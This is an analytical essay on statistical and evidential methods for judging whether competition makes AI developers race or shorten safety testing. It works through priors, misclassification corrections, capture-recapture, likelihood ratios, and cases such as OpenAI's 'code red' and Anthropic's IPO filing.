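| Challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | Perhaps, through early orders | Nobody until several vaccines had approval |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Yes | The United States, but not Germany |
| ICBMs, 1957–61 | American experts thought so | Both superpowers, but the Soviet Union much more slowly than feared |
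| Biological weapons after 1972 | Unclear | The Soviet Union, but not the United States |

None of these cases became a full race between two rivals. Researchers picked them because someone held back or misjudged a rival, so they aren't evidence that such races are rare.

A better method is to select cases in which there was an opportunity to race, then record whether a race followed. The political scientists Mahoney and Goertz proposed a rule for selecting such cases, the Possibility Principle. *Negative Case Selection*, a methods appendix, explains that researchers should count a case in which something did not happen only if it could have happened. For example, Luxembourg did not build an atomic bomb in the 1940s, but this is not evidence of restraint because it had no realistic chance of building one.

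The researcher would first define what counts as an opportunity, perhaps requiring that at least two rivals could afford the technology, knew about it, and expected to gain by having it first. The researcher would then look for cases in documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome, such as research proposals, budget requests and intelligence estimates, and record whether each side sped up, what it believed about the other, and whether that belief was correct. These records would separate two-sided races from cases where one side sped up because it wrongly believed the other was racing.

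Suppose this search finds 60 opportunities, and that both sides raced in 15, only one side raced in 9, and neither raced in 36. The base rate is 25 percent if a race needs two participants and 40 percent if one is enough. A stricter researcher might include only the opportunities that leaders discussed seriously. If that leaves 30 cases, including all 24 in which anyone raced, the rates double to 50 and 80 percent. The stricter rule removes cases in which nobody had a real chance to race, but it may also remove cases in which leaders rejected the idea most quickly.

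For AI companies, part of such a list already exists. Globaia found that the lead on Epoch AI's index passed from one company to another 12 times, and each change gave the other frontier developers a reason to hurry. With four other developers each time, there would be up to 48 responses to examine, including the uneventful ones. A researcher could check whether each developer released its next model early, shortened its tests or kept to its plan. Finding out what the plan had been would be the hardest part, because companies seldom announce release dates far enough ahead for anyone to see whether they changed them.

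## How to estimate how common a threat is from few cases

A researcher who went through those 48 possible responses would end up with a count, such as the number of companies that shortened their safety tests. Getting from that count to a claim like "most developers cut safety testing under pressure" takes several more steps, and each step can change the answer by a factor of two or more. The counts of companies, launches and cases in the worked examples below are hypothetical.

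The share of developers that cut testing under competitive pressure is the number that shortened or dropped tests because of a rival, divided by the number that had a rival close enough to worry them. A claim about how common this is also needs a period and a primary source, meaning a document or person with direct knowledge of how long the tests took.

An estimate of how common a threat is depends on which companies are counted and over what period. The denominator could be the five largest frontier developers, the twelve companies with published safety policies, or the 20 companies that, according to METR, had promised to publish such policies, 16 of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. If a hypothetical three companies had shortened their tests, "most" would be true only of the five largest. A company with a hypothetical 10 percent chance of cutting a test in any one year has a 27 percent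 chance of doing so at least once in three years.

### Where the 40 to 60 percent figure comes from

According to *AI Development Racing Dynamics*, a page on the online reference site Longterm Wiki, competition has shortened safety evaluations by 40 to 60 percent since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, with companies cutting safety work from 12 weeks to between four and six. This claim appears in a data field named "llmSummary", so a large language model (LLM) probably wrote it to summarise the page.

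*Racing Dynamics*, a research report that seems to come from an earlier version of the same site, credits the figure to the research organisation RAND. It also has a table of how long four kinds of safety work took before and after ChatGPT. In the table, red-team assessments, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, fell from 8–12 weeks to 2–4 weeks. The table doesn't name any companies or explain how anyone timed the work, and it gives its source as an "existing knowledge base page".

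The report then claims that RAND's "independent estimate" corroborates the table, but the table lists reductions of 68 to 87 percent, all above RAND's range of 40 to 60 percent. Some of the table's percentages also don't match the weeks it lists. A fall from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks is about 64 percent at the midpoints, while the table gives 68 to 70.

The RAND reference leads to *Extending Russia* (Dobbins, Cohen and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Army of ways to strain Russia's military and economy. It came out three years before ChatGPT, so it could not have measured what companies did afterwards. *Racing Dynamics* also mentions a RAND paper by Abraham and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma, but that paper models two countries mathematically and does not record how long companies tested.

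Tracing the 60 percent figure back therefore turns up no measurement. Companies may still have shortened their tests, perhaps by even more than 60 percent, but this figure isn't evidence that they did. Finding it on several websites adds no evidence if they copied it from one another.

Even a well-measured average would not show how many companies cut their testing. Suppose testing time fell by an average of 50 percent across ten companies. All ten might have halved their testing time, or five might have stopped testing while the other five changed nothing. The share of companies that cut testing would be 100 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

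*Racing Dynamics* has a similar problem with its claim that the industry spends 10,000 times as much on capability as on safety. It divides $100 billion of AI investment by $10 million of public-sector funding for safety, and attributes both numbers to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The $10 million leaves out whatever AI companies spend on safety, which is the spending that competition might reduce.

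### Three cases out of four

Suppose a researcher obtains reliable records from four companies and finds that three of them shortened their tests because of a rival. The observed share is 75 percent. A common way to avoid reading too much into such a small sample is *Laplace's rule of succession*. If *s* of *n* cases had the threat, the rule puts the chance that the next case will have it at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

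For three cases in four, that is 4/6, or 67 percent.

The rule assumes that every underlying rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before the researcher saw any cases. The formula can be derived by marking the unknown rate at a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each company then gets a random mark on the same line, and it has the threat if its mark falls to the left of the rate. After four companies there are five marks, which divide the line into six gaps. The researcher knows only the order of the marks, so the next company's mark is equally likely to land in any gap. Since three companies are to the left of the rate, four of the six gaps are too. In general, *s* + 1 of the *n* + 2 gaps are to the left of the rate, so the chance that the next company has the threat is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

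A belief about the rate before seeing the cases is called a *prior*, and the one in Laplace's rule is the uniform prior. Someone who doubts that companies often cut tests would start elsewhere. Statisticians commonly use a *beta prior*, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which works as if the researcher had already seen *a* cases with the threat and *b* without it. The estimate then becomes

(*s* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*).

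The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A sceptic might choose Beta(1, 9), which starts from an expected rate of 10 percent. After the same three cases in four, the sceptic's estimate is 4/14, or 29 percent.

The two researchers have the same records but disagree about whether "most" is true. The chance that the underlying rate is above one half is 81 percent under the uniform prior but only 5 percent under the sceptical prior. If they had found 30 cases in 40, their estimates of the rate would be 74 and 62 percent, and even the sceptic would put the chance of a rate above one half at about 96 percent.

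These formulas estimate a general tendency, so they are the wrong tool for a claim about a short, fixed list. If the claim covers only the five largest developers, and three of the four that the researcher checked had cut their tests, the share of developers that cut tests must be 60 or 80 percent. "Most" is then true regardless of the prior. If the claim covers twelve developers and eight remain unchecked, the share could be anything from 25 to 92 percent.

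A prior also can't correct for a biased sample. If the researcher heard about three of the four companies *because* they had cut their tests, the sample is weak evidence of how common such cuts are at other companies.

### No cases out of twelve

Finding no cases in a small sample doesn't prove that a threat is rare. Suppose a researcher examines twelve launches and finds that no company shortened its tests. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹², which is about 5 percent when *p* is 22 percent. The result is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any rate up to about 22 percent. Laplace's rule gives a single estimate of 1/14, or about 7 percent, but a cautious regulator may care more about the upper limit.

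Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates that limit and gives 25 percent for twelve cases. The limit falls below 5 percent only with 59 or more clean launches.

The calculation treats the launches as independent, much as simple tests of the arms-race counts treat each pair of states as separate evidence. If the twelve launches came from four companies, and each company always behaved the same way, there would be only four independent cases, and the upper limit would rise from 22 to 53 percent.

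It also assumes that the researcher would have noticed every shortened test. If the researcher would have noticed only half, the limit is 44 percent. Some methods miss far more. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, an AI model that looked for defects caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. A researcher with a method that weak would have about a 7 percent chance of finding nothing in twelve launches even if companies had shortened the tests in all of them. Because that chance is above 5 percent, the clean record would not rule out any rate at the 95 percent level.

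If the detection rate is known and steady, a long enough run of clean results puts an upper limit on the true rate, so *Catching One in Five* goes a little too far in concluding that a near-zero reported rate is uninformative about the true one. But checking more launches won't help if the method can't detect a particular kind of case at all. For example, someone who reads only press releases may never learn about a test that a company quietly cancelled.

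### Correcting for false alarms

A search can also find too many cases. Companies sometimes shorten tests because they have better software or a simpler model to check, and someone reading news reports may mistake this for a response to a rival. How well the search works is measured by its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it catches, and its *specificity*, the share of other cases it correctly leaves out.

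If developers shortened tests because of a rival in ten of 60 launches, a search with 80 percent sensitivity would catch eight of the ten. If its specificity were also 80 percent, it would wrongly flag ten of the other 50. The researcher would report 18 cases in 60, or 30 percent, when the true rate is 17 percent, and more than half of the flagged launches would be false alarms.

The *Rogan-Gladen formula*, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests, works backwards from the reported rate:

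true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is 0.10 divided by 0.60, or 17 percent. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the formula by treating the reported rate as the sum of real cases the test caught and false alarms. If specificity were 70 percent, false alarms alone would produce a reported rate of 30 percent, so the corrected rate would be zero. The table uses a reported rate of 30 percent throughout.

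| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 95% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 70% | 0% |
| 50% | 95% | 56% |

The last row shows that the correction can also raise the estimate. A search that rarely accuses a company wrongly but misses half of the real cases will report too few. In *Catching One in Five*, a reported defect rate of 10 percent would correspond to a true rate between 29 and 56 percent. The study presents this only as a rough illustration, partly because it measured sensitivity for patterns of defects rather than for individual steps in a conversation.

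To use the formula, a researcher has to measure how often the search is wrong by trying it on cases where the truth is already known. Researchers running large AI evaluations can often do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and checked the model on 164 pairs before correcting its results for 65,704 pairs. For safety tests, the known cases would have to be launches whose internal records had become public, and there may be only a handful of those.

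With so few labelled examples, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products and films, the specificity for one catalogue was based on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also sensitive to small errors when a search is barely better than guessing. If a search flags 60 percent of real cases and 50 percent of false ones, the formula's denominator is only 0.10. Each percentage point of error in the reported rate then moves the corrected rate by ten points.

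Using a range for the uncertain number is more honest. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study in which people reviewed possible faults in industrial machinery, assumed a false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) of 5 to 10 percent for recordings that were mostly easy to judge and 15 to 30 percent for a group with many borderline ones. If sensitivity were 80 percent and the reported rate were 30 percent, those ranges would give a corrected rate of 29 to 33 percent for the easier group and 0 to 23 percent for the harder one.

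It is easier to establish that an AI company shortened its tests than that it did so because of a rival. Researchers should therefore report how often companies shorten tests separately from how often rivals cause them to, with a wider range for the second rate. To judge the cause of each decision, they need other tools, such as likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence would be if a rival had caused the decision and if it hadn't.

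Having few launches adds further uncertainty. Suppose a search with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity flags three launches out of ten. The reported rate is again 30 percent, but an exact 95 percent interval around it runs from 7 to 65 percent. Correcting for the search's errors widens the interval to 0 to 75 percent, which is too wide to tell a rare threat from a common one.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

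Comparing two lists of cases can give some idea of how many are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If two fifths of the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about two fifths of all the fish in the lake.

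Suppose one researcher finds 20 shortened tests in news reports, another finds 15 in company documents, and six appear on both lists. The news reports contained six of the 15 cases in the documents, or 40 percent. If the news reports also contained 40 percent of all cases, the total would be 20 divided by 0.4, or 50. The two lists together contain 29 different cases, so about 21 would be missing from both.

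The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared cases. With five instead of six, it would be 60, and with seven it would be 43. Mistakes on the lists also change the estimate. If five of the 20 cases from news reports were false alarms that did not appear in the documents, removing them would lower it from 50 to 38.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Famous cases break this assumption because they tend to appear on both. The extra overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate is too low.

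An invented population shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are really 100 shortened tests, of which 20 are famous and 80 obscure:

- the news reports contain 12 famous cases and 8 obscure ones;
- the company documents contain 9 famous cases and 6 obscure ones.

If the lists are independent within each group, they should share about 5.4 famous cases (12 × 9 / 20) and 0.6 obscure ones (8 × 6 / 80). That makes 20 cases on one list, 15 on the other and six on both, as before. The formula again gives 50, but the true number of cases is 100.

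The researcher could estimate the famous and obscure cases separately and add the estimates, but the two lists would probably share at most one obscure case. One match would give an estimate of 48 obscure cases, and no matches would give no estimate. Searching somewhere that fame has less influence, such as a random sample of launches, would be more useful.

Copying between lists makes the estimate too low, as fame does. If the second researcher began with the first one's list, the matches would show only that they had used the same source. The estimate can be too high when two searches cover different sources, such as English-language and Chinese-language news, because they will share few cases even if each is fairly complete.

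Capture-recapture estimates only the number of cases, so calculating prevalence also requires the number of launches. If the shortened tests came from 200 launches, the prevalence would be about 15 percent using the 29 known cases, 25 percent using the estimate of 50, and 50 percent using the true total of 100.

### When the starting assumption decides the answer

The sceptical prior in the four-company example began at 10 percent, but the right starting point is debatable. A researcher could look at how often technology companies delay products for safety reasons, how often scientists rush when they have competitors, or how often AI companies have broken other promises. A frontier developer belongs to all of these reference classes, and each could give a different rate.

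Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main accounts of probability have a version of it, including the one that treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. The problem is often thought to affect only people who define probability as the frequency of an event in a group of cases, since they have to say which group. If Hájek is right, a researcher can't escape the problem by choosing a prior instead of a reference class, because the prior needs a justification too.

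*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* gives a more optimistic account of situations where people make many predictions at once. An insurer with thousands of customers can test which way of grouping them best predicts claims. According to the paper, though, statistics alone can't determine the right reference class for an individual case. Five frontier developers are much closer to an individual case than to thousands of customers.

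Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how to work with this uncertainty when there are no past successes to count. He took 1956 as the start of AI research and counted each year without AGI as a failed trial. Laplace's rule then gave a 20 percent chance that someone would develop AGI by 2036. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest because he deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI, but the method applies to other questions.

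Davidson noticed that the same rule, applied in 1956, would have put the chance of AGI within ten years absurdly high, at 91 percent, or at 99 percent if each trial lasted a month instead of a year. This is because the uniform prior gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, however short or difficult the trial is.

He therefore replaced the 50 percent with a *first-trial probability* based on reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year was reasonable. He also had to choose when to start counting, what to count as a trial, and how many *virtual successes* to assume. Virtual successes are the imaginary positive cases in a beta prior, and assuming fewer makes the estimate respond faster to new evidence.

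With one virtual success and a start in 1956, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gave a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. First-trial probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 gave chances of about 1 to 9 percent. Measuring trials by growth in the total work of AI researchers instead of by calendar years doubled the central result to 8 percent. Davidson's overall estimate was also 8 percent, but he reported a range of 1 to 18 percent and described many of his choices as highly subjective.

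A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a plain-language explanation of the method, objected that the idea of a "first trial" of AGI makes no sense. Davidson agrees that research isn't literally a series of trials, but argues that his results depend on the inputs rather than on this simplification. The objection is weaker for safety tests, because each launch is a distinct event and a company either shortens its tests for it or doesn't. But companies learn from earlier launches, so the chance that they shorten tests may change from one launch to the next.

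In Davidson's terms, the sceptical prior of Beta(1, 9) has a first-trial probability of 10 percent and one virtual success. The table keeps the first-trial probability at 10 percent, varies the number of virtual successes, and compares the results with those from the uniform prior. Both sets of observations are invented.

| Prior | Estimate after 3 cases in 4 | Estimate after 30 cases in 40 |
|---|---:|---:|
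| Uniform | 67% | 74% |
| 10 percent, half a virtual success | 39% | 68% |
| 10 percent, one virtual success | 29% | 62% |
| 10 percent, two virtual successes | 21% | 53% |

With four companies, a researcher should report that the estimate runs from 21 to 67 percent and say which prior produced each end. Picking one number from the middle would hide that whether the estimate is above half depends on the prior. With 40 companies, the range would narrow to 53 to 74 percent, so the estimate would be above half under all four priors. But there are not 40 frontier developers. A researcher could reach 40 cases only by counting several launches from each company, and those launches would provide less evidence than 40 independent cases.

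## How to tell competition from other causes of a decision

Suppose a company launches a model in March instead of May, a week after a competitor launched a stronger one. The competitor may have been the reason, but the engineers may also have finished early, investors may have wanted revenue sooner, or the managers may have seen little danger in skipping some tests. Researchers cannot observe what the company would have done without the competitor. They can only compare how well each explanation predicts the emails, schedules and statements related to the decision.

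The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Suppose 60 percent of companies that hurry because of a rival mention the rival in their planning emails, and 15 percent of companies that hurry for other reasons also do. An email that mentions the rival then has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that the company hurried because of the rival. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of 1 does neither.

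People easily forget to ask about the 15 percent, the share of companies hurrying for other reasons that also wrote an anxious email about a rival. Such an email is weak evidence of competition if managers everywhere write them. If the share were 60 percent instead of 15, the ratio would be 1 and the email would be worthless as evidence.

*Odds* are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50 percent is odds of 1 and 20 percent is odds of 0.25. The rule for updating them, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

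new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds of *o* convert back to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*). After reading the email, someone who started at 50 percent should be 80 percent sure that the rival was the reason, and someone who started at 20 percent should be 50 percent sure. A researcher can multiply in more evidence in the same way, but only if each piece is independent of the others. Two emails that repeat the same rumour count as one piece of evidence.

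### Two tests for a single decision

Political scientists who study individual decisions often use *process tracing*. They follow the steps from a supposed cause to its outcome and look for the evidence each step should have left.

A *hoop test* looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. If the company moved its launch because of a competitor's new model, it must have chosen the new date after it learned about that model. A January calendar that already showed the March date would disprove the claim. Passing the test supports the claim only weakly, because the timing would often fit even if the competitor had made no difference.

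A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that is hard to explain unless the claim is true, such as a dated message in which a manager moves the launch and names the competitor as the reason. Many companies that hurried because of a rival would leave no such message, so failing to find one weakens the claim only slightly. The table shows both tests with invented probabilities, starting from even odds.

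| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if the evidence turns up | Probability if it does not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The last column assumes that the researcher could have seen the evidence if it existed. AI companies keep most of their internal messages private, so an outsider learns almost nothing from failing to find smoking-gun evidence.

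### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Goldman (2025) described this in *Fortune* as an alarm over Google's comeback, and noted that Google had declared its own "code red" over ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. To judge whether Google made OpenAI hurry, we need to test whether OpenAI would have released GPT-5.2 later without Gemini 3 Pro.

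The memo supports the claim that OpenAI moved the launch because of a rival. A company that did so would probably also have raised an alarm internally. But Altman could have raised one without changing the launch date, because his aim was to improve ChatGPT in general. If the chance of such a memo was 80 percent if a rival caused the move and 20 percent otherwise, its likelihood ratio is 4.

The release date is weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, but launches in this industry are usually close together. A typical model led Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. If a new leader had appeared exactly every seven weeks, a launch on a random day would have had a 47 percent chance of coming within 23 days after one. If the chance is 70 percent for a company hurrying to answer a rival, such timing is about 1.5 times as likely for that company as for one launching on a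 random day.

There are also signs that the launch was planned earlier. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months". OpenAI executives added that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. These signs fit a launch that was on schedule, but they also fit one that was brought forward, because a company can only do that if the model is nearly ready. If the chance of seeing them was 63 percent with hurry and 90 percent without, the likelihood ratio for hurry is 0.7.

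Starting from even odds, the calculation is 1 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 4.2, or a probability of 81 percent. But the memo and the date may not be independent, because anyone who knows that Altman raised an alarm over Gemini 3 ten days before the launch already knows that the launch came soon after Gemini 3. Without the date, the odds are 2.8 and the probability is 74 percent.

These ratios are only illustrations, and the memo's ratio affects the result most. A sceptic who thinks chief executives often declare emergencies might give the memo a ratio of 2. The probability would then be only 58 percent if the date is left out.

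The most direct evidence is a report in The Verge on 5 December that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later that month but had moved it forward to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. A planning document with the same content would be nearly conclusive. A report from unnamed people is weaker, especially as The Verge also noted that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems or a shortage of server capacity. Sun (2025) reported the same change a day later but took it from The Verge, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

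Simo said on the record that the code red "helps with the release of this model" but was not the reason it came out that week. OpenAI had a reason to say this whether or not it was true, because a company does not want its new product to look like a panicked response. If the report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the denial has one of 0.8, the probability rises from 74 to 87 percent.

The customers' tests don't settle the matter either, because OpenAI could have finished GPT-5.2 before Altman's code red memo and still have chosen the release date with Google in mind. Kahn points out that several weeks of testing would mean OpenAI had finished the model before the memo. But Gemini 3 Pro came out 13 days before the memo. If the customers had GPT-5.2 for three weeks, they received it on 20 November, two days after Google's launch.

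Even if the claim is true, the effect on speed was small. A launch planned for later in December could have moved by at most 20 days, after many months of development. Altman also delayed work on advertising and AI agents to free people and computing power for ChatGPT. That shift is much better established than the change of date, since Simo herself described it. It fits the definition of competitive pressure, even though it slowed some products.

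Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, and that OpenAI expected to end the code red in January. OpenAI was responding to the harm it thought Google might do to its business.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, is more confident about the cause. He models two companies whose AI improves the longer they work on it, but the first to release wins a larger share of the market. Both release earlier than a company without a rival would. Qi presents the code red as a "predictable equilibrium outcome" of such a race. The episode fits his model, but that is weak evidence if other explanations fit too, and he doesn't compare them. In his model, even a company without a rival releases earlier than is best for society, because it ignores the harm to other people. An early release therefore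 doesn't by itself show that competition was the cause.

### What the case doesn't show about safety

None of this is evidence yet that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less. The company may have finished its safety tests in November and planned to wait for a convenient launch date. It may have run every test on time while customers tried the model, or it may have dropped the last two weeks of testing. Altman's memo and the December date are about as likely in all three cases, so their likelihood ratios for the safety claim are close to 1.

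Simo said that OpenAI was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety" and released models only when it was confident that staff had followed the safety protocols. A company would say this whether or not it had shortened its tests. The benchmark results she mentioned measure how the model behaves, for example when a user talks about self-harm, not how long anyone looked for other dangers.

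A hoop test for the safety claim would compare a test plan from before 18 November with a log of the tests OpenAI ran. If the log matched the plan, the claim would fail. A written request for the safety team to skip a test so that the company could launch before Christmas would be a smoking gun.

Without such records, the answer depends on a guess about how often hurried launches involve shorter tests. Someone who is 81 percent sure that OpenAI hurried, and who thinks one in four hurried launches involves shorter tests, should put the chance that OpenAI both hurried and shortened its tests at about 20 percent.

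### Who gains from blaming rivals?

Much of the evidence about AI companies is testimony, because the records are private. The likelihood ratio of a statement is the chance that a person would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false. People who gain by making the statement may make it either way, which brings the ratio close to 1.

When Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival developers carried on. Qi quotes this as evidence of a race, and competition may well have been the real reason. But a company that had changed its mind because of money, or because it had become less worried, would also prefer to blame its rivals, because that makes the change look unavoidable. If 90 percent of companies under real competitive pressure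 would give this explanation, and 60 percent of other companies would too, then a company under real pressure is only 1.5 times as likely to give it as one that isn't.

OpenAI had the opposite incentive in December 2025. Executives have a reason to play down competition when they launch a product and to emphasize it when they abandon a promise. A researcher would find rivals cited in nearly all explanations for abandoned promises but in hardly any launch interviews, so collecting only one kind of statement would be misleading.

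### What Anthropic told investors

Companies have less freedom in a prospectus. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages list risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is very critical of the company, accepts that a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

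Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes the trade-off between speed and safety unusually clearly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the company warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who accept fewer limits. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes the same words, which confirms the wording but doesn't show that the slowdown is real.

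Legal liability makes such a warning less informative than it seems. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything that might go wrong. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings at the University of Florida, says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A statement that something "could" happen is also hard to prove false. Anthropic might have included this warning even if its safety measures had delayed it by only a day.

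Anthropic also isn't admitting in this warning that it has cut its safety work. If anything, the warning suggests that Anthropic still takes some precautions its rivals don't, because otherwise it would have no such slowdown to warn about.

A draft of the prospectus also described new models as the source of growth. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. The company also said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety, but did not disclose how much it spent on safety research.

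Yeni Şafak adds that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to keep releasing models, but the figure doesn't show whether that reason came from competition or from customer demand. Customers might have switched to the newest Claude just as quickly if no other company had sold anything similar.

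In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing as a statement that Anthropic won't pace its development alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Many investors would want to hear this, so a company that was privately willing to slow down might write the same thing shortly before selling its shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated how much it would give up for safety.

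Statements about past events deserve more weight than warnings about the future. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date, but still believes there was some delay, because a false claim would have been a legal risk. A prospectus is therefore better evidence of facts that a court could later check than of the company's reasons for acting.

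### Former employees

People who have left a company no longer depend on it for a salary, and some of them attended the meetings where it made its decisions. But they may still own its shares, work for a competitor or have a grievance. Their knowledge also goes out of date within months.

A more serious problem is that people who speak in public aren't typical. At a company with 1,000 employees, for example, 100 might believe that it cut safety tests because of a rival. If ten of those 100 resign and speak to journalists, and only one of the other 900 does, ten of the eleven public statements will support the claim, even though only a tenth of the staff believe it.

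This selection effect matters much less when a former employee describes something that others can check, such as the date on which a manager cancelled a test. One witness with a dated email is better evidence than ten with the same general impression. Reporters often record a different kind of testimony. Wang and Soni mention that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and that a former colleague, Jacob Coxon, held a similar view. The agreement between someone who stayed and someone who left is informative, but their warnings are about how dangerous AI is, and both could be right even if competition had never changed a decision at Anthropic.

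### Asking 272 experts

Outside experts have less to gain, and there are more of them. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each of the three rounds, the experts could read one another's ratings and reasons and revise their own. The experts rated severity only for the risks they knew well.

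The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the highest rating on the list, shared with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments carried on as usual, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95 percent interval from 12.0 to 21.6 percent. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. With practical and cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7 percent.

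When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent. The result depends partly on whether one asks specialists how bad a risk would be or asks all the experts what worries them.

The study can't test the safety claim because its question included that claim as a premise. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as an AI "race" in which rapid development increases "the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". An expert could give a low rating either because they doubted that competition has this effect or because they accepted that it does but expected little damage. The 16.6 percent is an estimate of how much harm a race might do, and it provides little evidence about whether rivalry has made any company less careful.

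Agreement among the experts is also weaker evidence than you would expect from their number. Suppose 100 experts agree with a claim, and each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If the opinions were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 14,000. But if all 100 experts had formed their view by reading the same report, and that report had a ratio of 4, the combined ratio could not be more than 4.

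AI experts read many of the same papers and news stories, and few have seen a company's internal test schedules. An expert who had read the unsupported claim that competition shortened safety evaluations by 40 to 60 percent would be more worried without being better informed. The Delphi method also makes later answers less independent, because participants see what others think. This is often worthwhile because it helps them correct misunderstandings and consider arguments they had missed, but it means that the answers from the 272 participants can't be counted as 272 separate observations.

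The narrow interval around the estimate has the same limitation. It shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, and would be just as narrow if one source had misled all the experts.

### Self-serving and true

Leading AI companies may also gain from the rules they ask for. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that American developers have warned about the dangers of Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, while those models undercut the developers' prices. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, said that asking for slower development at that point was "very suspicious timing". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute fears that governments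 will let the companies form a "safety cartel".

A safety rule could protect a large company from competitors. Suppose a rule cost every developer $50 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 at $35 billion, so Anthropic would pay about 0.14 percent of its revenue. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would pay half of its revenue. If the rule also banned open-weight models above a certain capability, it would remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competitors.

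A company that says "We would slow down, but our rivals won't let us" is arguing for a rule that binds everyone, and a company that wanted such a rule for commercial reasons would make the same argument. Critics can have interests too. Companies that give their models away, for example, would benefit if governments dismissed the warnings as a sales tactic.

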